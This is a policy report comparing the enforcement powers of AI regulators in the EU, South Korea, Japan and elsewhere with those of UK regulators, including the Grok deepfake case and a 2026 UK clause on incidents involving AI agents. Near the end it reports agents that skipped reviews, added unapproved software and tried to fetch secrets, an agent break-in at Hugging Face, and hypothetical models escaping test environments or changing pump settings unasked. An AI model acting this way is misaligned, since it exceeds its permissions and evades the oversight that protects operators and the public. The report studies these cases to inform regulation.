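The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that the Commission has put in place the structures and skills it needs. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can hire outside experts for evaluations. This is a reasonable answer for an occasional investigation, but it is less convincing if several developers need testing at once, because few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model. Many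 of these outside evaluators have worked for a developer, and the Commission has to consider any contracts from at least the previous 12 months when it judges whether an expert is independent.

The Commission says it prefers informal talks with companies and will use its powers where talks are not enough. It can point to some results, since most of the relevant companies signed the code and were giving the AI Office information before it could compel them. Some of the delay in enforcement also comes from the law, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model for compliance only after it has requested documents, read them and found them insufficient.

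Eleven weeks after the first requests, the Commission was still analysing the replies. In that time, Anthropic and OpenAI had launched at least five new models between them. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that fines will take much longer. It opened its first case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, so four months without a fine is normal. The lack of any announced evaluation is more concerning, because the AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without waiting for a breach, and the summer's incidents gave it an obvious reason to do so.

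The criticism about political pressure is the hardest to assess. Most of the major companies are American, and the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. It has since kept to the August 2026 date for frontier models while postponing other parts of the Act, and it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice.

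Those steps are easy to take, though, and the US government has less reason to retaliate over a questionnaire than over the recall of a model. Fear of tariffs could explain why the Commission has gone no further, but so could a small staff, a cautious legal procedure or companies answering its questions. An order to withdraw an American model would be much better evidence of how freely the Commission can use its powers.

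## South Korea, Japan and other countries: institutes alongside ministries with powers

South Korea and Japan both have an AI law and a safety institute, but neither institute can compel developers as the European Commission can. In South Korea the science minister holds the legal powers and also runs the institute. The Japanese government can look into harm from AI and advise companies about it, but the law sets no penalty for ignoring the advice.

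### South Korea: one minister runs the institute and enforces the law

The South Korean government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a state research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute that studies AI risks. The Act therefore gave the existing institute a legal basis.

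Article 12 of the Act covers the institute. The Act's official contents list (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) groups it with the articles on plans, councils and a policy centre. The safety duty on developers is in Article 32, investigations are in Article 40 and fines are in Article 43. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that the science minister is responsible for both enforcing the Act and operating the institute.

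This should make it easy for a worrying test result to reach someone who can act on it, but it gives the institute's staff no rights over companies. Article 39 covers delegating authority and entrusting tasks, so the minister may be able to assign part of an investigation to the institute. It is unconfirmed whether any minister has done so.

The safety duty covers very few models, if any. The threshold is 10^26 arithmetical operations in training, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. A model must also meet several other conditions, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. In January 2026 the government believed that no model in the world met them all, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Developers have launched several generations of models since then, so this may no longer be true. Officials called the duty a world first,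 although the EU's safety duties for frontier models had applied since August 2025.

The Act also regulates "high-impact AI", which it defines by use. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists uses such as loan assessments, medical devices and nuclear safety. The Korea Herald reports that the government counted only fully automated systems in critical sectors, and thought no domestic service qualified yet. So when the Act took effect, two of its three main sets of duties applied to almost no companies. The third requires companies to disclose that content comes from AI.

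Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has no office in South Korea but offers a model there that does meet every condition. It may have to appoint a local representative. According to Cho's *Could you be fined for AI content?* (2026), this duty applies to foreign companies with worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million), Korean revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily Korean users. In January, OpenAI and Google met at least one of these tests, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The representative must send the ministry the results of the company's safety measures, which gives the ministry a limited power to require information.

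The minister can open a fact-finding investigation after learning of a suspected breach or receiving a complaint, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. If Larkfield has broken the Act, the minister can order it to correct or suspend its conduct. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) cites Article 40(3) for this power. A suspension order would presumably end the breach, but it is unclear whether it could also keep the whole model off the Korean market. It is also unclear whether investigators could run their own tests on the model without Larkfield's consent.

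The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry can impose it only on a company that has ignored an order. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists more grounds, including refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a representative. If the newspaper is right, Larkfield could turn inspectors away without being fined until the minister ordered it to let them in. The law firm's list is more detailed and probably more reliable.

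Either way, the fine is tiny for a frontier developer. The European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion about 30,000 times as much. Postponing a launch by a day would cost Larkfield more than the maximum Korean fine. Companies will therefore take the ministry's orders seriously only if they care about their reputation in South Korea or about staying on good terms with its government.

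Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, attributes such mild penalties to the ministry's priorities. Officials suggested informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting the AI industry, and had to include some regulation to win over activist groups and progressive legislators. Park is not neutral, since he campaigned for a different kind of law and helped to draft amendments. But the Act fits his account, as more of its provisions promote AI than regulate it. The chair of the legislation committee also told colleagues to pass the bill first and fix it later, comparing this to setting off "with the passenger doors open".

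American companies also lobbied. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government in 2025 to clarify how its investigatory powers would work and not to make outside certification compulsory. Park writes that the government considered such views carefully because of its alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and its need for American technology. South Korea has much less economic weight than the EU, so it would probably find it even harder than the EU would to order an American model off its market.

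The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year before it uses its powers, and said it might extend this. Cooley describes the grace period as a delay in fines. The Korea Herald, reporting on a ministry briefing, adds that officials will not carry out fact-finding investigations during the period either, and will instead offer companies advice and a help desk. On that timetable, the ministry will not open its first investigation before 22 January 2027. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has made any exceptions.

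Amendments to South Korea's AI Basic Act that took effect in July 2026 direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). They also provide support for people who struggle to use AI. Companies were still asking for clearer criteria for high-impact AI. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has since begun an early review of the whole Act with industry, academics and civil society.

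*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that the Act should drop computing power as a criterion because it predicts risk poorly. It recommends that the National Assembly instead amend Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings.

Publication would put some pressure on developers, and testing systems in use would catch problems that a computing threshold misses. But the institute can probably already test public products as any customer could. Authorising it to test would only widen its mandate, since developers would still have no duty to give it deeper access.

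### Japan: advice without penalties

Japan's government set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 without a dedicated law. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and had about 23 staff that year. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the government seemed to be moving towards stronger rules at the time. But the AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 contains no penalties, and none of its 28 articles mentions the safety institute (*Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, official English version, Japanese Law Translation, 2025). The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) describes the law as a statement of policy aims, not a set of rules for the private sector.

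The law relies on guidance. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed citizens' rights, and to use the findings to guide, advise and inform companies. Under Article 7, businesses using AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures.

If Larkfield's model leaked the personal details of people in Japan, officials could study the case, ask Larkfield for its records and recommend a fix. They could also turn to the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and every cabinet minister. Article 25 allows the headquarters to ask private companies for cooperation when it finds this particularly necessary. Article 7 makes cooperation a legal duty, without giving the government a means of enforcing it. A request from the prime minister would be politically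 hard to ignore, but Larkfield would face no penalty under the Act for ignoring it.

Publicity is supposed to supply some of the pressure that Japan's law otherwise lacks. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* summarises the government's tools as "guidance, advice and announcement". An announcement could name a company that refused to fix a problem. Article 16 of the act is vaguer, mentioning providing information and taking "other necessary measures" but not naming anyone.

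Publicity should work best on a company that sells to Japanese ministries, banks or hospitals, because these customers are likely to listen to the government. A foreign developer with few Japanese customers has less to lose. The process is also poorly suited to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, because officials are only required to analyse cases in which someone has already infringed citizens' rights. Article 16 also allows other research, so officials could study an unreleased model if its developer agreed.

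There is little evidence on whether this approach works with frontier developers, and no confirmation that any of them has changed a model in response to advice under the Act. The Act does not require the government to publish how many companies it has advised or how many followed the advice. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company changed its model because officials asked or because it already planned to.

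Japan has enforceable laws outside the Act. The Cabinet Office presents the Act as working alongside existing laws, so the data protection regulator, for example, keeps its powers. Under the Act, the government must also review how well the Act works and take any measures it finds necessary. Parliament could add penalties later, and that possibility may persuade some companies to cooperate.

### Institutes elsewhere

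The table covers six more countries. Much of the information on regulation comes from Park's survey of national AI laws, and Araujo and colleagues described the Chinese network as it was in 2024. "Not confirmed" marks points that official sources have not settled.

| Country | Institute and host | Legal basis | Power to compel developers | Who holds enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, May 2024 | Not confirmed | Sector regulators; powers over frontier models not confirmed |
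| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the federal industry ministry | Government decision, November 2024 | Not confirmed | Existing regulators; the bill for a general AI law lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government announcement, November 2025 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other partners under the IndiaAI Mission | Government announcement, January 2025 | Not confirmed | Sector regulators, under existing laws |
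| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security; lead body not confirmed | Government decision, January 2025 | Not confirmed | The European Commission, for general-purpose models |
| China | No single state institute; a network of research organisations | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities |

In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network and could not tell whether its members' projects depended on it. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and other authorities have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI content. These authorities have strong powers over AI, but in 2024 those powers had no visible connection with the network.

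India, like British ministers, prefers to regulate AI at the point of use. Its November 2025 guidelines state that sector regulators should govern AI applications and that the country does not yet need a separate law. As in Britain, this leaves a gap for dangers that fall outside any one sector. Canada had planned to go further, but its bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended at the prime minister's request. The Korean term "high-impact AI" came from that bill.

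The institutes also work together. Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to form an international network, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Kenya and the EU. In July 2025 members held a joint exercise on testing AI agents, covering cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. That December they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made AISI its coordinator.

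Shared methods make results harder for developers to dismiss, because institutes in different countries are less likely to get conflicting answers about the same model when they test it the same way. But the network has no binding authority over developers or its own members. Coordinating the network gave AISI no right to the models that the White House reportedly asked developers to hold back in September 2026, even though the United States was also a member.

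South Korea is the clearest example of a legislature naming an institute in a statute without giving it powers. Article 12 probably makes the Korean institute harder to abolish than the Australian one, which ministers created by announcement. But neither institute is known to have a right to demand a model that Larkfield refused to hand over. The Korean institute could at least report the refusal to its minister, who might be able to investigate once the grace period ends.

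## How established regulators compel disclosure and change

Some British regulators have powers over other companies that AISI lacks over the invented developer Larkfield. They can demand a company's records, send in inspectors, order changes, stop dangerous work and punish companies that refuse. Parliament gave them these powers in statutes that also set out what companies must do. None of these regulators has a general right to demand a frontier model because it might be dangerous, but their cases show how long such powers take to use and how they can fail.

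### Ofcom and a website that did not answer

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The act covers search engines and services where users share content with one another, such as social media and forums (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). These services must keep illegal content away from users, remove it when it appears and protect children from harmful material.

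Ofcom's basic tool is the information notice, a set of questions that a company must answer by a deadline. Under section 100 of the act, Ofcom can also require a company to test its systems while officials watch remotely. Section 104 lets it obtain a report from an outside expert, called a skilled person, at the company's expense. Schedule 12 covers audits and the right to enter premises. In June 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) listed the "potential use of new inspection powers" among its plans for protecting children, which suggests that the regulator had relied mainly on written requests until then.

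On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent an information notice to 4chan, an American message board, asking for the record of its risk assessment for illegal content. BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* (2025) reports that 4chan did not reply and that Ofcom opened an investigation in June. The site also ignored a second request, for its worldwide revenue. In October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for the two failures and ordered it to supply the information. Ofcom also set a daily penalty of £100 for as long as 4chan failed to respond, up to 60 days.

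The most 4chan could owe under that decision was therefore £26,000, although the act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. 4chan had sued Ofcom in an American court in August, and its lawyer had said it would not pay. Six months after its first demand, Ofcom still did not have the risk assessment.

Ofcom has since imposed larger fines. In September 2026 it fined the pornography provider Xgroovy £700,000 for lacking effective age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring an information request, according to Mondaq's *UK Online Safety Update*.

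*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) describes the procedure Ofcom has to follow before it punishes a company. Ofcom gathers evidence and sends the company a provisional decision. The company can respond in full before Ofcom makes its final decision, which can order specific changes as well as a fine. The company can then appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which checks whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally but does not decide the whole case again.

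Ofcom cannot shut down a service on its own authority. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from the service, or to make internet providers block it in Britain. Ofcom (2026) says that the law sets a high bar for blocking, and that it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

### The Information Commission and a five-year dispute

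The Information Commission enforces data protection law. It was the Information Commissioner's Office until 30 September 2026 and still uses the name ICO in public. Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) explains that a board now makes the decisions that a single commissioner used to make, but the regulator's legal powers have not changed.

The Data Protection Act 2018 gives the commission three main kinds of notice:

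- An *information notice* demands documents or answers.
- An *assessment notice* is a compulsory audit. The company has to let officials in, show them documents and equipment, and allow them to watch how it handles personal data.
- An *enforcement notice* tells the company what to do or stop doing, and can ban it from using personal data altogether.

The maximum fine for ignoring a notice is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the most serious breaches, and the EU's AI Act also sets a single limit for both.

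A ban on using personal data could be very disruptive for Larkfield, because the text used to train models usually contains information about people. But the commission has to connect its case to personal data. If Larkfield's model explained how to make a nerve agent without involving personal data, the commission would have no obvious grounds to intervene.

The British regulator's case against Clearview AI shows how long a determined company can resist. Clearview, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. The British regulator and its Australian counterpart began a joint investigation in July 2020. In November 2021 the British regulator said it provisionally intended to fine the company just over £17 million. In May 2022 it fined Clearview £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting British residents'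 data and delete what it held.

Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were by then foreign law enforcement and security bodies. Two years later the Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal. More than five years after the investigation began, the tribunals had still not decided whether the fine was justified.

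The regulator got a much quicker result from Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat. Snap had added a chatbot, My AI, built on OpenAI's technology, and the law required it to assess the risks to users' personal data. In October 2023 the regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice, warning that it might stop Snap from offering the chatbot in Britain until it had done an adequate assessment. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. Snap wanted to keep the chatbot on the British market and could do so by improving its assessment, whereas Clearview disputed whether British law applied to it.

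### The Financial Conduct Authority: a hold over the firm's permission

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a person who does regulated financial business in Britain without permission or an exemption can go to prison for up to two years. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers and whether they guard against crime. Under section 55L of the Act, it can place requirements on a firm's permission, such as an order to stop taking new customers. A requirement can take effect immediately if the FCA reasonably thinks this necessary, and the firm can challenge it in the Upper Tribunal.

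In 2021 the FCA reviewed how new online banks guarded against financial crime and found serious weaknesses at Starling Bank. Starling agreed to a requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers until its controls improved. But between September 2021 and November 2023 it opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 such customers. In January 2023 the bank discovered that its automatic screening had checked customers against only part of the sanctions list since 2017. The FCA opened an investigation and, 14 months later, fined Starling just under £29 million. The act sets no upper limit on such fines.

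Starling broke the requirement for more than two years, despite having agreed to it and needing permission to trade. Somebody therefore has to check that a company is obeying an order to change something. For an AI model, this would probably mean retesting the model after the developer said the problem was fixed.

Section 166 of the act lets the FCA require a report from a skilled person, and the firm pays, so the FCA does not need to employ an expert on every subject. It can choose the skilled person itself or approve the firm's choice. This power was the model for Ofcom's similar one, and it would suit a technical field where the state struggles to match private salaries.

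But an expert's report does not give a regulator power to act on the findings. In January 2014 the FCA appointed two consultancies to examine how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. They reported in September 2016 that bad treatment was widespread. That November the bank set up a complaints process and announced refunds of fees, at an expected cost of about £400 million. The investigation probably helped to bring about the refunds, but in July 2018 the FCA said that it could not discipline the bank, because Parliament had left most lending to businesses outside its remit.

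### Safety inspectors: stopping work first and arguing later

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive can enter a workplace, question people and take copies of documents. If they find a machine or substance that seems dangerous, they can have it dismantled or tested.

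An inspector who finds a breach can issue an *improvement notice*, which gives the employer at least 21 days to fix it. If the inspector thinks an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, they can stop it at once with a *prohibition notice*. They don't need to prove a breach first or wait for an accident. Disobeying either notice is a crime, punishable by an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison.

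The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. In urgent cases, the employer therefore has to comply, and bear any losses, while it waits for the tribunal's decision.

Inspectors can be wrong. In April 2013, inspectors visited Captain, an offshore oil installation that Chevron ran in the North Sea. They judged that corrosion had made the stairs and walkways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed and sent the metal for laboratory tests, which showed that people had been in no danger of falling through it. The tribunal cancelled the notice, and Chevron paid no fine. The inspector argued that the tribunal should have considered only what he could have known at the time, but in February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled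 that the tribunal could use the later test results.

The inspector had acted on a visual check and a few blows to the metal, and better tests later proved him wrong. An official who stopped the release of Larkfield's model after a few days of testing would run a similar risk of being wrong. The Supreme Court's approach seems sensible for both cases, because it lets inspectors act early on limited evidence and lets companies correct them with better evidence.

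In England and Wales, the inspectorate can also prosecute if a safety failure injures people. In September 2016 a court fined Merlin Attractions, the operator of Alton Towers, £5 million over a 2015 rollercoaster crash that injured 16 people.

Nuclear operators face stricter rules. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to run a nuclear plant without a licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence. An operator has to write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the plant is safe, and run the plant within the limits set in that case. It also needs the regulator's consent to restart a reactor after certain shutdowns.

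In March 2018 the operator EDF shut down Reactor 3 at Hunterston B in Scotland for a planned inspection. Engineers found about 370 cracks in the graphite bricks of the reactor's core, more than the 350 allowed by the safety case. In an earthquake, damaged bricks might block the rods that shut the reactor down. EDF had to produce a new safety case, which the regulator's specialists examined before allowing the reactor to restart in August 2020 for about six months, until another inspection. EDF closed it for good in November 2021.

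The burden of showing that the reactor was safe was on EDF, which could sell no electricity from it for almost two and a half years while it did so. The lost sales were a strong incentive to supply evidence, but a very expensive one if the reactor was safe all along.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation can also prosecute over weak computer security. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 for security failings between 2019 and 2023.

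### What makes the powers work

The table compares the regulators' powers with those of AISI. The Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation share a row because their inspectors have similar powers, although only nuclear plants need a licence of this kind.

| Body | Require information | Inspect and test | Order changes | Prohibit | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Information notice; expert report | Audit, entry and remote viewing of tests | Final decision after an investigation | Only through a court order | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
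| Information Commission | Information notice | Assessment notice; search with a warrant | Enforcement notice | Ban on using personal data | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Demand for documents; expert report | Investigators; search with a warrant | Requirement on the firm's permission | Restriction or removal of permission | Unlimited fine |
| Safety and nuclear inspectorates | Demand for answers and documents | Entry, examination and testing | Improvement notice | Prohibition notice; nuclear licence | Prosecution; unlimited fine, and prison for some offences |
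| AISI | None | None | None | None | None |

A regulator needs a legal duty to hold the company to. Ofcom could fine 4chan without deciding how dangerous the site was, because 4chan had not supplied a particular document that Ofcom had the right to request. Duties to produce a document are easy to enforce, but a company can meet them with a poor one. The duty in the 1974 act is much broader and concerns safety itself. Inspectors and courts can apply it partly because they can use decades of engineering standards to judge what is reasonable. Frontier AI has few agreed standards, so a regulator could probably enforce a duty to test and report sooner than a duty to make models safe.

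The penalty for not answering a regulator has to be large enough to make answering the better choice. Ofcom fined Xgroovy about 23 times as much for lacking age checks as for failing to answer. Staying silent did not help Xgroovy, because Ofcom could check the site from outside. Nobody outside Larkfield can check an unreleased model that way, so a small fine for refusing access would weaken enforcement much more.

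A right of appeal protects companies from mistakes such as the one on Chevron's installation, and makes it easier for Parliament to grant a power. But a badly designed right of appeal can make the power useless. A company can normally wait until its appeal is decided before obeying an enforcement notice from the Information Commission. If the same rule applied to an order against releasing a model, Larkfield could appeal, release the model next month and argue about the order for years. The rule for prohibition notices would keep the model off the market during the appeal, so it would need a tribunal that could hear the case within days.

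The regulator also needs staff who can assess the answers it receives. The graphite measurements in a safety case would have been little use to officials who could not check the calculations. The FCA can get some of this expertise from skilled persons, but its own staff still have to ask the right questions and judge the report.

### Grok: a strong regulator without a duty to enforce

Ofcom had money, lawyers and strong powers when users of Grok, xAI's model, began producing large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X, the social network where Grok has an account, on 5 January 2026 and gave the company four days to explain. X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent legally binding requests for information the following week.

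X fell under the act because its users share content with one another. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the act treats a Grok-generated image like any other image once somebody posts it. Ofcom could therefore ask whether X had assessed the risk before changing Grok, and whether it had removed illegal images quickly.

But people could also use Grok through its own app and website. In February, Ofcom explained that the act does not cover a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

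- Its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other.
- It does not search several websites or databases to answer them.
- It cannot generate pornography.

The act usually does not cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, even when it covers the chatbot itself, unless the images are pornographic or users can share them with each other. For pornography, the provider's duty is to keep children out with age checks. Ofcom could therefore consider whether xAI had adequate age checks on the standalone service, but could not investigate the company for creating illegal images of real people. The maximum fine of 10% of worldwide revenue made no difference, because xAI had not broken a duty that Ofcom could enforce.

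Another regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could address part of the problem. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into the development and use of Grok, to determine whether X and xAI had handled personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards.

Ofcom still had some influence over xAI. In October 2026, Ofcom reported that after it contacted the company, now called SpaceXAI, the standalone service had blocked users from generating images of real people in revealing clothes. The company later stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image generator. Both changes were voluntary, like the fixes developers make after AISI's tests. But Ofcom was already investigating X, part of the same group, and was considering a case against xAI over age checks, so the company had more reason to cooperate with Ofcom than developers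 have with AISI.

Voluntary restrictions also have gaps. Reuters found that Grok kept generating sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

Ofcom promised to give its investigation into X the highest priority, but progress has been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that by 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on whether X had broken the law, including over the images that started the case. Ofcom had found that some pornography on X remained available to accounts that had not proved the user's age. The binding requests led X to fix this, and Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children so that it could concentrate on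 illegal content.

### How Parliament changed the law

Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime. On 6 February 2026 it also became a crime to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). Parliament had passed that change in 2025, before the scandal. It applied to the people who made or requested the images and did not require the chatbot's developer to prevent such images.

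Ten days later the government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the act's duties on illegal content. It added new clauses to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament and became law on 29 April. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes the main changes. Platforms will have to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report from the victim. It becomes a crime to disobey an Ofcom decision about such images, or to make or supply tools that produce fake intimate images ("nudification" tools) or child abuse images.

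The platform makes the first judgement about whether the 48-hour duty applies. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the duty does not apply if the platform considers that the picture is not an intimate image under the law, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for the subject. On 26 November Ofcom was still consulting on the codes that will explain how companies should comply.

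Parliament let ministers extend the illegal content duties to chatbots through later regulations, rather than imposing the duties itself. The power is in section 216A of the Online Safety Act, which the Crime and Policing Act added. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that ministers can use it to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit certain serious crimes. If they do, providers could face the Online Safety Act's full fines.

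Henry VIII clauses let ministers rewrite an act of Parliament. Both houses can approve or reject the resulting regulations but cannot amend them. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises a network of online safety campaigners, said the changes could add the equivalent of a third to the existing act (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). Other critics feared that companies would find it easier to lobby a few ministers than a whole Parliament, and to challenge rules that Parliament had barely debated. Elena Martellozzo, who studies online sexual abuse, was less worried because the powers apply only to specific harms.

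Woods pointed out that the new clause had to fit a bill about crime, so it covers illegal content but not harms such as addiction to chatbots or damage to mental health. She called the result "a partial solution". In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised in *Growing up in the online world* (2026) to keep under-18s away from chatbots that mainly offer sexual content, using powers from a separate act on children and schools.

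The government took the power quickly but has been slow to use it. On 25 November, nearly eleven months after Ofcom first contacted X, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described the illegal content duties on chatbot providers as something the government "plans to introduce". The act still did not cover some chatbots.

Section 216A could eventually be used for more than images, because the crimes it covers include terrorism and weapons offences. Ministers could perhaps require Larkfield to assess and reduce the risk that its chatbot would help a terrorist. But the power concerns internet services and harm to people in Britain, so it would be much harder to use against a model that Larkfield was still testing internally.

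## British attempts in 2026 to turn findings into legal duties

On 26 October 2026 the House of Lords agreed a government clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The clause would let ministers write regulations for investigating incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an agent. Those regulations could allow inspectors to enter premises, run tests and collect evidence, and could impose penalties on companies.

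The bill was still not law on 1 December. Ministers had not accepted proposals to give AISI powers of its own or to create an emergency off switch for AI, and two parliamentary committees had asked for a much wider law.

### A cyber bill with little in it about AI

The bill updates 2018 rules that require operators of critical services to protect their computer systems. According to 10 Downing Street's summary, it toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. It also requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours and raises the fines for failing to comply. These duties fall mainly on organisations that an attacker might target, so the invented developer Larkfield would not come under them merely because its model was good at hacking.

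Ministers introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament. During its first full debate in the Lords in July, critics complained of an "AI-shaped hole", according to *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026). A week later the government abolished the science department, which had written the bill. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over the bill and proposed 64 government amendments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

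By then OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and ministers were under pressure to respond. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government was considering how the bill could help people understand and guard against the risk of losing control of AI. He mentioned near-miss reporting, and said he would discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

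In a speech the same day, the minister promised more broadly to "legislate wherever necessary." ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes him telling developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though they were free to ignore this advice.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even a duty to report incidents was only under consideration, she said, and it might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, rather than to AI companies.

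The government tabled its AI clause a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers were now seeking a new power, so Polo's first complaint no longer applied. Her other two still did, because the detail would come in secondary legislation (regulations ministers make under an act) after a consultation with industry.

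### What the clause would let ministers do

Passing the bill would not by itself require Larkfield to do anything about its agents. Ministers would first have to consult, write the regulations and take them through Parliament.

Suppose they had done all this, and an agent built on Larkfield's model then changed pump settings at a British water company without being asked, cutting off the supply to thousands of homes. Depending on the regulations, inspectors might be able to demand the agent's records from the water company and Larkfield, enter their premises, and test the agent to find out why it changed the settings. A company that refused could face a penalty.

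The clause could therefore lead to three of the five powers: to require information, to inspect and test, and to penalise. On Smith's reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government could similarly inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that did not comply. She does not mention a power to order a developer to repair a model or take it off the market. If inspectors found a fault in Larkfield's model, they might need a different law to make the company fix it.

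The clause also concerns incidents, whereas AISI does much of its most useful work before anything goes wrong. If AISI tested Larkfield's next model and found that it regularly tried to escape from its test environment, there might be no incident for inspectors to investigate. AISI could still only warn Larkfield and ministers.

Near misses are a related weakness. In the opinion article *Cyber security*, Miller, chief technology officer of the security firm HelmGuard, describes what the firm found when it began monitoring its own AI agents. They changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the firm's defences stopped it. Many of these actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person checking the result would probably have missed them.

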